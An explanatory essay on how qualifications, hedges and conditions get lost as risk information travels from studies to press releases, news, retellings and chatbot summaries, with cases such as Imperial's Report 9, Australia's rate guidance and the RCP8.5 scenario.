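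Critics have argued that the task itself produces this result. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017), which defends the finding, shows how that could happen. If most of the true rates are low, estimates that are too high can be further off than estimates that are too low. Simulated participants who answered at random then seemed to prefer good news. When the rates were balanced, the simulated bias vanished, but real people still showed one. *Optimism where there is none* later reported a similar asymmetry for neutral events, where neither direction is good news, in three experiments with 300 people in all. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports that this result did not replicate, and the dispute remains open.

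Thaler (2020) asked people factual questions, for instance about cancer survival rates, and had them give a figure they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them that their figure was too high or too low. Since they had thought both equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust the source more or less. Trusting it more when the news was good would therefore show a preference for good news. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024), with more than 1,500 participants, the estimated preference was close to zero. The experiment deliberately left out news that bears on people's self-image, so it doesn't rule out an effect of political loyalty.

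A financial stake alone doesn't seem to make people favour the evidence that suits them. In *Belief updating*, participants judged from coloured balls which of two urns a computer had chosen, and some stood to earn a larger bonus if it was one urn rather than the other. They responded equally to balls that pointed towards the larger bonus and balls that pointed away from it, and on average their estimates were close to the correct probabilities. If a landlord with property below a dam underestimates the danger, his financial stake may not be enough to explain it.

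### The same pattern without wishful thinking

Sunstein also offers an explanation that does not involve motivated belief. He imagines that Joe gives a 10% chance to 5 degrees of warming, 30% to 6 degrees and 20% to 7, and spreads the rest over other values. Joe says 6 when asked for one number.

Suppose Joe's best estimate is 6 degrees, which he gives a 30% chance, with 20% for 7 degrees and 10% for 5. He takes a forecast to support its central figure twice as much as a figure one degree away, and four times as much as one two degrees away. If scientists announce 7 degrees, he multiplies his chances for 7, 6 and 5 degrees by four, two and one. This gives 80, 60 and 10, so his best estimate rises to 7. If they announce 5 degrees instead, he gets 20 for 7 degrees, 60 for 6 and 40 for 5, so his best estimate stays at 6. Joe appears to listen only to bad news, though he treated both forecasts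 alike. Sunstein's team recorded only people's single best estimates, so they can't rule this out.

Different views of the source can produce both asymmetries. A doubter who thinks climate scientists are alarmist might expect them to announce that things are worse 90% of the time when that is true and 60% of the time when things are better. If she starts from even odds, an announcement that things are worse should raise her belief that they are worse only to 60%. An announcement that things are better should raise her belief that they are better to 80%, because she thinks alarmists rarely give good news when it is false. A strong believer who thinks scientists are too cautious should respond more to bad news.

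People may also respond less to a forecast that is far from their own view, since they have some reason to doubt a source that reports something they find very improbable. Weak believers in the first version started at an average of 3.6 degrees, close to the middle of the good-news range and far below the bad-news range. But distance can't explain why strong believers changed their estimates twice as much after bad news as after good news, because they started at 6.3 degrees, about equally far from the middle of each range.

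Some evidence on personal risks counts against a purely rational explanation. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compared people with a simulated reasoner that followed the rules of probability, and only the people favoured good news. Testing this for climate forecasts would require measuring each person's full range of expectations and their trust in the scientists before showing them any news. Even then, the experiment would show only whether people updated their beliefs correctly given their distrust, which might itself be unreasonable.

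### Caveats as grounds for delay

Some organizations have exploited scientists' caveats. In 1954 American tobacco companies published a newspaper advertisement saying that, according to distinguished authorities, there was no proof that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. An internal memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy in 1969: "Doubt is our product." The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on emissions, told the public in the 1990s that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well, but its own scientific advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basic science was "well established and cannot be denied".

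Quoting some facts and leaving out others isn't necessarily dishonest. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Alternatives to Antagonism* describes the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz's argument that, where causes are complicated, "all uses of facts are selective". An honest sceptic also has to choose among the facts, but he says in public what he believes in private and can name evidence that would change his mind. A campaign that asks for more research whatever the last round found is using uncertainty as a reason for delay.

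An honest sceptic also accepts that the outcome could be worse than expected as well as better. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* points out that greater uncertainty about the climate implies greater expected damage. This is because damage may grow faster than temperature. If damage grows with the square of the warming, warming that is certain to be 3 degrees causes 9 units of damage. An even chance of 1 degree or 5 degrees also averages 3 degrees, but the expected damage is 13 units. Someone who cites the wide range as a reason to wait is considering only the low end.

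Sceptical messages can shift opinion, at least briefly. Giachini, Rossello and Ciambezi (2026), in *A Survey Experiment on Climate Change Beliefs, Opinions, and Actions*, showed 1,633 Italian adults three social media posts each. Some saw posts from the IPCC, some saw posts from the CO2 Coalition, which disputes mainstream climate science, and the rest saw posts about gender equality. After adjusting for the influence of the survey itself, they found that the CO2 Coalition's posts lowered belief that humans cause climate change by an estimated 4.7 percentage points. The IPCC's posts had no reliable effect on that belief, though they raised belief that climate change is real by 2.6 points. Many participants already gave the highest possible answers, so the IPCC's posts had less room to raise them. The CO2 Coalition's posts also promoted the benefits of carbon dioxide, so the experiment can't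 show how much scientists' own caveats alone would have changed opinion.

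## What happens to the caveats between the report and the headline?

Caveats can also disappear when nobody is trying to exploit or suppress them. Few residents of the town will read the engineers' letter about the dam. Most will read a news story based on a press release, glance at the headline, hear about it from a neighbour or ask a chatbot for a summary. Researchers have measured how caveats are lost at each of these steps, usually one step at a time and mostly for findings about health and climate.

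### From the paper to the press release

Some hedges disappear before the authors release a finding. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may", "could" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a 23% drop. This fits with authors using language models to polish their prose, but the count doesn't show whether the missing hedges were needed, and other fields may differ.

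The press release comes next. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They looked for advice more direct than the paper's, stronger claims about causes, and claims about people that the paper had made only about animals, cells or simulations. They ranked claims about causes on a seven-step scale, on which "might increase cancer risk" is below "can increase cancer risk", which is below "increases cancer risk". They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it ranked higher than the paper.

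| Type of claim | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated, after a faithful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell research applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these figures, about seven in ten of the news stories that exaggerated a causal claim followed a press release that had already done so, though journalists often get the blame. The true rates of exaggeration may be higher, since the figures exclude exaggerations already in the paper. But some of the stronger advice was probably a reasonable rewording for people who wanted to know what to do.

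In a follow-up, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) examined 534 press releases from leading journals. They found less exaggeration than in the earlier study, at 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims. This may surprise the many scientists who assume that they are the ones who restrain press officers, because scientists usually have less say over a journal's press release than over their own university's.

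### Do caveats cost coverage?

Overstating a finding did not clearly help a university press release get into the news. In the university sample, 57% of the releases that exaggerated a causal claim led to at least one news story, against 50% of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gaps for the other two types of claim were about the same size and just as uncertain. Among the journals' releases, those that exaggerated advice were less likely to be covered (34% against 53%) and those that exaggerated causal claims were more likely (66% against 49%), though the second gap could also be due to chance.

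Caveats don't seem to put journalists off either. In the two samples that Sumner and colleagues pooled, only 14% of releases about correlations contained a caveat about cause, such as a line saying that more research is needed to show whether vitamin D itself prevents bowel cancer. Of the releases with such a caveat, 63% led to news coverage, compared with 47% of those without. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48% and 56%, but there were only 29 such releases.

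When a press release included a caveat about causation, journalists kept it in 46% of their stories. They added one in 10% of stories based on releases that had none.

All of this is correlational, and press offices that write careful releases may differ in other ways. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). Nine UK press offices sent them 312 releases shortly before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to receive one of four kinds of suggestion: wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement of whether the study could show cause and effect, both of these, or only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

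| Outcome | Suggestion made | No suggestion | Release had the feature | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| News included a statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Release with such a statement got coverage | 53% | 56% | 66% | 52% |

The first two columns of figures keep the random assignment, and only the small improvement in headlines was statistically reliable. But the comparison was weak, because press offices turned down 45 of the 111 statements the researchers suggested and many releases in the comparison groups were already cautious. The last two columns sort the releases by what they contained, which gives larger differences but loses the benefit of randomization. Still, the releases are the most likely source of the headlines and caveats.

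The fear that a caveat will lose a finding its coverage thus has little support. However, a caveat in the release often fails to reach the reader. In the trial, four out of five stories left it out, a higher share than in the earlier samples, perhaps because the trial counted only statements about cause and effect. Sumner and colleagues also warn that journalists might ignore caveats more often if every release had one. Press officers do seem willing to change. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found less overstatement after the Cardiff team's research.

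### Keeping the words and losing the scale

A hedge can also lose its meaning when it is repeated word for word. In September 2013 the IPCC announced that humans were "extremely likely" to have caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. The IPCC uses this phrase to mean a probability of at least 95%. The press release used it in the first line of the main text but explained it in the closing paragraph.

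Collins and Nerlich, in *How certain is 'certain'?*, gathered 1,906 English-language news items that mentioned the IPCC in the two weeks around the announcement. Of these, 923 used words such as "likely" or "certain" about the report. Only 225 implied that the words belonged to a numerical scale, for instance by printing "95–100% probability" beside them, and another 47 stated this explicitly. "Extremely likely" appeared 449 times, and journalists put all but 16 of these in quotation marks or attributed them to the scientists. Readers could therefore tell that somebody had chosen the wording, but most of the items gave no sign that it stood for a number.

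According to Collins and Nerlich, James Painter found much the same in a 2013 study of how newspapers in six countries covered three IPCC reports. The IPCC's ideas of confidence and likelihood appeared in 44% of the articles, but only 27 of 177 explained them. In Britain, 13 of 29 articles used the ideas and two explained them.

Without the scale, this warning probably looks weaker, because readers tend to take such phrases as less certain than the IPCC intends. Long explanations may not help. After the 2013 report, several outlets ran articles on what scientists mean by 95% certainty, but Columbia Journalism Review cited research suggesting that such articles can leave readers thinking scientists haven't reached a firm conclusion. Budescu's results suggest that printing a number beside the phrase would help more.

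### Passing a warning from person to person

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) examined how a warning changes as people pass it on in conversation, using 15 chains of up to 10 people. The first person in each chain read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then talked about it with the second person, who talked about it with the third, and so on.

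In a typical chain of retellings, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second repeated 13 of them and the last repeated three, all distorted. People also added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Losses were heaviest at the start and then settled at about 20% per retelling. At that rate, a piece of information has about a one in nine chance of surviving ten retellings. Accounts from different chains also became less alike. Among the first speakers, 53% of what one person mentioned was missing from another's account, and among the tenth speakers, 87% was missing.

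Statements that made triclosan sound safe or useful disappeared faster than statements that made it sound dangerous, so the accounts grew more negative. People's own sense of the danger moved toward the account they heard. The researchers describe this with a simple formula:

new view = old view + *s* × (share of negative statements − old view)

A person's view is a rating of the danger from 0 to 1, and *s* measures how far a message moves that view. In the experiment, *s* was about 0.45, so someone who rates the danger at 0.5 and hears an account that is 80% negative would move to about 0.64. In computer simulations, each person then slanted the message toward their own view before passing it on. After 50 retellings, most messages had become strongly positive or strongly negative, and even a neutral message among neutral people could end up at either extreme. Because the simulations assume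 this slant, they show what it would lead to but don't test whether real people have it.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, asked whether dread makes this worse and whether people can repair a message by going back to the source. People passed written messages along 14 chains of eight positions. Seven chains were about nuclear energy and seven were about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position, where one person read the original documents as well as the latest message and the other read only the message.

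Messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall, 74% against 65% for food additives. They also grew significantly more negative along the chain, while those about additives did not. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity rises faster for dreaded risks, but they found no significant difference between the two trends when they compared them directly. The data support a higher level of negativity for nuclear energy better than a faster rise.

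Rereading the originals cut the rate at which the sixth person distorted statements from 61% to 20% and added many new statements, but it did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements in the nuclear chains. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement, so the University of Warwick's press release overstated the result when it said the neutral information had "virtually no effect" on people's increasingly negative outlook.

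The two experiments show that accounts lose detail and become more negative. They don't show that people came to overestimate the danger, because neither compared people's final beliefs with the scientific evidence. Neither experiment tracked probabilities, conditions or time spans separately.

### Summaries by chatbots

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from 10 language models. They checked whether each summary made a broader claim than the original by dropping a quantity or a reference to the people studied, turning a past-tense result into a present-tense one, or turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young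 people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim of this sort. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Asked simply to summarize | Also asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
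| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Running a model at its least random setting made broad claims rarer. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad claims are sometimes warranted and that many of these summaries still contained words like "may". Their measure is also strict, counting even a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which few readers would notice. But readers may not agree on what an unquantified claim such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" covers. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such claims differently.

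Peters and Chin-Yee compared chatbots with people using 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad claim that the experts' summaries had. If the experts had made broad claims 30% of the time, for instance, the chatbots would have made them 68% of the time, only a little more than twice as often. The comparison left out the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts. Specialists writing for doctors are also probably more careful than most people who retell research.

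The study's own press release is a small example of the problem. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* opens with the claim that chatbots "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% comes from one model with one prompt, and it measures how often the wording was broader than the source's, which may or may not make it inaccurate. With the same prompt, the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 4%.

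*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested hedges more directly. It gave three small or inexpensive models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) 1,200 clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia", and asked for either a summary for clinicians or a plain rewrite for patients. The models left out about half of the medical claims or more. They preserved the original level of certainty in only 34 to 46% of the claims they kept, turned about two in five into definite statements, and added doubt to about 2%. Rewrites for patients, who are least able to check, were generally less accurate than summaries for clinicians. The exact figures are uncertain because the hedges were identified by software, which a human check found to be right 82% of the time.

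The models did better when the prompt told them to keep uncertain statements uncertain, preserving the level of certainty in 43 to 63% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee had asked only for no inaccuracies, which may be why their request failed. A user who wants the caveats kept should probably ask for that explicitly, and still check the output.

Newer models have not closed the gap with careful human writers. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material ranging from science news to European law. Judges who didn't know which summaries were human preferred the human ones in 66 to 90% of comparisons. They rated the human summaries as more faithful to the source, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The study did not count hedges, so it can't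 show whether these models turn "possible" into "definite" as often as the smaller ones did.

### Why the qualifications go missing

Qualifications are easy to cut when a text is shortened, but length doesn't explain every change in certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which had language models rewrite texts repeatedly, found that certainty shifted even when the new version was about as long as the old one. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the human summaries were shorter than the models' but more faithful. Length can explain why the triclosan accounts lost detail, but not why they lost the reassuring details first.

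Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that language models drop caveats because the people who rate their answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research that also found models favouring helpfulness and decisiveness over expressions of doubt. Neither paper establishes that the ratings are the cause. An inability to recognize hedges is a less likely explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash classified them correctly 78% of the time in a test by Du and colleagues.

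The effect of news value is harder to assess. The press-release studies found no consistent reward for exaggeration, but press officers may exaggerate because they expect one. Many may not mean to exaggerate. Sumner and colleagues point out that simpler, more direct sentences can overstate a finding by accident, and that press officers say in interviews that they feel a strong duty to avoid hype. News value clearly affects which dangers get attention. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025), an analysis of 20 years of US risk news, found that the "War on Terror" and COVID-19 crowded out coverage of other risks. Studies of routine health findings do not show how editors treat a sensational claim, such as the 1998 paper's suggestion of a link between a measles vaccine and autism, or an estimate of the odds that AI causes human extinction.

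Some evidence suggests that retellers' own alarm makes their accounts more negative. In the triclosan chains, people who thought the chemical more dangerous passed on a more negative account, but the correlation was only 0.25, and the researchers collected the danger ratings after the conversations, which may have changed them. Jagiello and Hills also measured people's views beforehand. A view 10 points more worried was associated with a message about 2 percentage points more negative, while receiving a message 10 points more negative was associated with passing on one about 6 points more negative. Within each topic, the effect of prior worry was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. People seem mostly to have passed on the slant they received. General stress doesn't seem to make accounts more negative. A later experiment with triclosan articles, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification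 of Risk Perception*, found the opposite.

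## Why does the "if" drop out of conditional forecasts?

A conditional forecast gives the chance of harm if a stated condition holds. Someone who hears the number without the condition will naturally mistake it for the overall chance. The odds of a rebuild were even, so this error made the danger from the dam seem twice as great as it was.

### Three figures for one danger

Rebuilding the spillway removed that danger altogether, but most safeguards leave some of it. Suppose that a chemical plant has a 20% chance of a serious leak over its lifetime without new safety valves and a 2% chance with them, and that the odds are even that the owner will fit them. The overall chance is the average of the two figures, weighted by how likely each situation is:

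0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

A neighbour who hears only "20%" thinks a leak is nearly twice as likely as it is. She also doesn't learn that valves would remove nine-tenths of the danger, so she may sell her house instead of signing a petition for them. A neighbour who hears only "2%" may decide that valves are a waste of money, though the risk is that low only if they are installed. If the two neighbours talk, they will probably conclude that experts disagree by a factor of ten, even though one engineer gave both numbers.

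Quoting only the overall figure of 11% doesn't solve this. That figure suits an insurer who has no influence over the owner, but a regulator deciding whether to require valves needs to know the 18-point gap between the two conditional figures. The overall figure also changes whenever the owner's intentions seem to change, falling from 18.2% if there is a 10% chance that he will fit the valves to 3.8% if there is a 90% chance. An engineer whose public estimate fell from 18% to 4% would seem to have reassessed the plant, when he had only become more confident that the owner would fit the valves.

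### An epidemic that nobody let run

On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London, led by Neil Ferguson, published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. Their simulation produced about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no control measures and people did not change their behaviour. The researchers did not expect this condition to hold. They called it "unlikely" in the same paragraph, and had already warned that people would very probably become more careful without being told to.

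Report 9 also considered other conditions. Isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping older people away from others might halve the deaths, but would still probably leave hundreds of thousands dead and demand for intensive care at eight times hospitals' capacity. The researchers therefore preferred suppression, meaning much wider restrictions, kept up or repeated until a vaccine arrived. Donaldson (2020), in *Extensive social distancing required*, credited Report 9 with Britain's change of policy that month.

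Britain locked down on 23 March. Two days later Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths would now probably stay below 20,000, and some American commentators announced that he had slashed his forecast from half a million. He replied that his team's view of the virus had not changed. Critics kept citing the 510,000 figure as a failed prediction, although its condition was never met. The 20,000 forecast deserves the criticism more, because Britain did lock down and its official death count still passed 40,000 in early June.

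Report 9 put the "if" next to the number, but not every paper does. When the government published a related modelling paper of 2 March, the paper carried an added note from Imperial College London (2020) explaining that it described a reasonable worst case for planning, not the most likely outcome. The public needed that explanation, though the officials who first received the paper may not have.

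### When a date replaces the condition

The IPCC (2018) reported that in model pathways that exceed 1.5°C of warming only slightly or not at all, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. These figures describe what meeting a target would take, and they don't forecast emissions or a catastrophe in 2030. On the day the report came out, *The Guardian* wrote in its headline that the world had 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, and campaigners soon shortened this to "12 years left". In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez described young people's fear that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She kept an "if", but turned 2030 from a milestone on the way to a target into the date of the disaster. She later said she had not meant it literally.

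The slogan had some basis, since the pathways did require steep cuts within 12 years. But it left out the 1.5°C target, so nobody could tell from it that missing the milestone meant more warming and more damage rather than a sudden end. Emissions did not start falling rapidly in 2020, and *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that scientists now regard some overshoot of 1.5°C as unavoidable. That is consistent with what the IPCC wrote, but someone who remembers only the slogan may call it a false alarm in 2031.

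The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) had the same trouble with a reassurance. In March 2020 it cut its main interest rate to 0.25% and promised not to raise it until employment was recovering and the bank was confident that inflation would stay between 2 and 3%. In November it made the test stricter by requiring actual inflation to be sustainably in that range, which would take a tight labour market and much faster wage growth. It added that it did not expect to raise rates for at least three years, and in February 2021 it changed this to "until 2024 at the earliest". Its guidance combined a rule about when rates would rise with a forecast of when the economy would satisfy the rule.

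Many people took the Reserve Bank of Australia's guidance on interest rates as a promise. The governor, Philip Lowe, objected when a journalist called it a pledge, but the bank's own review, published in November 2022, found that the date had come to dominate the message. In May 2022, some 20 months before 2024, the bank judged that its conditions had been met and raised rates. This followed its rule, although its forecast had been wrong, and much of the public thought it had broken its word. That November, Lowe told a Senate committee he was sorry that people had acted on the guidance and now regretted it, and he accepted that the bank had failed to communicate its caveats. On leaving office, he said the guidance had defined his term, according to *RBA reverts to providing guidance despite previous mistakes* (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2024).

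It is harder to say how many borrowers relied on the date. At the peak in 2021, close to 45% of new housing loans had fixed rates, but those rates were unusually low, and a borrower who was sure that rates would not rise had less need to fix. The loan figures therefore don't show whether borrowers trusted the bank or just wanted a low rate.

According to the review, a date is easier to understand and remember than a set of economic conditions. The conditions were also hard to follow, because the bank never made clear what "sustainably" meant. When Lowe mentioned wage growth of 3%, commentators took it for a new target. The bank was also holding down the yield on a government bond that matured in April 2024, which seemed to confirm the date. Its board considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this would "muddy" the message and weaken the policy.

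That worry makes it hard to blame the borrowers. Guidance of this kind stimulates an economy by getting people to count on low rates, so the bank wanted them to believe the date. It said nothing publicly about what would happen if the recovery came early. Investors were less trusting, and by about February 2021 financial markets had begun to price in earlier rises. The bank now prefers guidance that covers only a short period, has fewer conditions and usually gives no date.

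### A worst case called business as usual

RCP8.5 is a high-emissions scenario that scientists have fed into climate models since the early 2010s. The 8.5 is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that the scenario reaches by 2100. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) assumed no climate policy, a population of 12 billion, slow technological progress and almost a tenfold increase in coal use by the end of the century. About 90% of the no-policy scenarios available at the time had less heating.

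Many scientists and journalists remembered that the scenario assumed no climate policy but forgot its other assumptions. The paper contributed to this by calling the scenario a "relatively conservative business as usual case". Riahi told Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, that he wished he had been clearer about what he meant. RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four standard scenarios given to climate modellers that had no climate policy. This probably helped make it the default picture of a world without climate action, and hundreds of papers called it business as usual.

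Energy experts in a survey cited by Hausfather gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance even in a future without climate policy. If there were a 50% chance of such a future, and RCP8.5 were impossible with climate policy, its overall chance would be 2.5%. Some researchers thought it much more likely, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by 2100 at 35%.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome, and argued that realistic baselines make for better policy. Several replies defended the scenario more than its label, "business as usual". The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the label but didn't think the change very substantive. The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* accepts that such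 high emissions are unlikely but defends the scenario as a tool for modelling local impacts. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design the scenarios, pointed out that thawing tundra could release enough methane to cause similar heating even if human emissions were lower. These are good reasons to study RCP8.5, but they don't make its emissions likely.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the likelihood of RCP8.5, at least up to 2050. Woodwell Climate's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* reports their finding that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and that the scenario was also the best match to current and stated policies until mid-century. But a running total is a weak test, because it includes the years of rapid growth before the early 2010s and can stay close to the scenario for some time after yearly emissions have levelled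 off. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) write in *Factcheck* that emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, a middle scenario.

Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, worried about the political use of a lower warming forecast. A newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather, which argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming. The columnist's misuse of that figure doesn't make it wrong, but the lower figure has conditions too, and people can drop those just as easily. When Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimated 2.8°C by 2100 in *On the death of RCP8.5*, they assumed that current policies would continue. Their range ran from 2.1 to 3.7°C, and warming would continue after 2100. A reader who remembers only "3 degrees, not 5" misses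 the policy assumption, the range and the later warming.

The critics won the argument over the label "business as usual". Climate Matters, a University of Hamburg blog, quotes the IPCC's 2022 report as concluding that nobody should present high-end scenarios that way. In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (van Vuuren and colleagues, 2026) set out the scenarios for the next round of climate models. It left out emissions as high as RCP8.5's because they had become implausible. President Trump then posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

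The IPCC had neither designed the scenario nor said any such thing, as McSweeney and colleagues point out. A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, so it isn't refuted if those assumptions turn out to be false. Some papers, however, presented RCP8.5 as where the world was heading, which was a forecast, and a poor one. Trump's own White House had described this error accurately a year earlier, when it objected in an executive order to presenting the scenario as a likely outcome.

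### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast is self-defeating if people's response to it stops it from coming true. Suppose the 20% figure alarms the owner of the chemical plant and he fits the valves. The chance of a leak falls to 2%, so there is probably no leak, and the neighbours remember the engineer as having predicted one that never happened.

A resident might start out thinking it equally likely that the engineer is right and that he is an alarmist. If he is an alarmist, the chance of a leak is 2% with or without valves. Once the owner fits the valves, the chance is 2% on either view, so decades without a leak are no evidence about which is correct. Even if the owner had done nothing, the absence of a leak would have been fairly weak evidence. It would have had an 80% chance if the engineer was right and a 98% chance if he was an alarmist, so it should raise her belief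 that he is an alarmist only from 50% to 55%.

Forecasters whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can say that the warning prevented it, even if the forecast was bad. The claim deserves belief only with some evidence that people acted in time and that their actions could have prevented the disaster.

There is plenty of evidence that people acted in response to COVID-19. Imperial's researchers estimated that between 3.2% and 4.0% of the population of 11 European countries had been infected by 4 May 2020, whereas Report 9 had projected that an uncontrolled epidemic would eventually infect 81% of people in Britain and the United States. They also estimated that interventions had averted about 3.1 million deaths in the 11 countries, including 470,000 in the UK, according to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020).

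However, that last estimate can't show that the modelling was right. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* explains that the researchers compared the deaths that occurred with those their model predicted without interventions. If that prediction was too high, the estimate of lives saved was too high by the same amount. The estimate also attributes to government measures the lives people saved by choosing to stay at home, which Report 9 had predicted many would do.

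Scientists also differ on whether RCP8.5 was retired because progress averted it or because it was never likely. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new scenarios, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Van Vuuren told the same publication that it had never been likely. Hausfather and colleagues think both are partly right. Expected warming under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5. But the average no-policy scenario had only about 3.5°C of warming, so they attribute about 0.7°C of the difference to progress and the other 1°C to RCP8.5 being too high a baseline.

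They stress that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The warnings also can't be credited with the whole 0.7°C. Solar power became cheap partly through research that began in the 1950s, and Hausfather and colleagues expect costs would have kept falling without the Paris climate agreement.

The Australian guidance may also have been slightly self-defeating. Low rates were meant to speed the recovery, and a faster recovery would end them sooner. The review couldn't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the bank's other measures, so its size is unknown.

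### Keeping score

For a conditional forecast to be scored fairly, the forecaster has to write down the harm, the deadline and the condition before the outcome is known, in terms that an outsider can check. An outsider could check "the owner has fitted the valves by 2030" but not "inflation is sustainably within the target range", because in practice only the bank's board could say when that was true. The forecaster also has to give a separate probability of the harm for each way the condition could turn out, and should give a probability for the condition itself. When the deadline passes, judges score the forecast whose condition held and mark the others as untested.

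A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the owner fits the valves and there is no leak, the engineer's 2% forecast scores 0.0004, and the even odds on the valves being fitted score 0.25. The 20% forecast gets no score because its condition wasn't met. A critic who scored it anyway would give it 0.04, a hundred times the score of the 2% forecast.

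Testing the 2% forecast takes many plants with valves. Among 500 of them, about ten should leak, and 40 leaks would discredit the forecaster. Testing the 20% forecast takes plants without valves, which may differ in other ways. If owners fit valves first at the plants that worry them most, the protected plants could leak as often as the rest and make good valves look useless.

There are too few epidemics to check forecasts against hundreds of outcomes, and no country met Report 9's condition that governments take no measures and people not change their behaviour. Archiving the model with its code and inputs would let others enter what governments and people did and compare the predicted deaths with the actual ones. Some of the assumptions can also be checked separately. Report 9 assumed that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of those infected would die.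 Case records and antibody surveys can test both figures without an uncontrolled epidemic.

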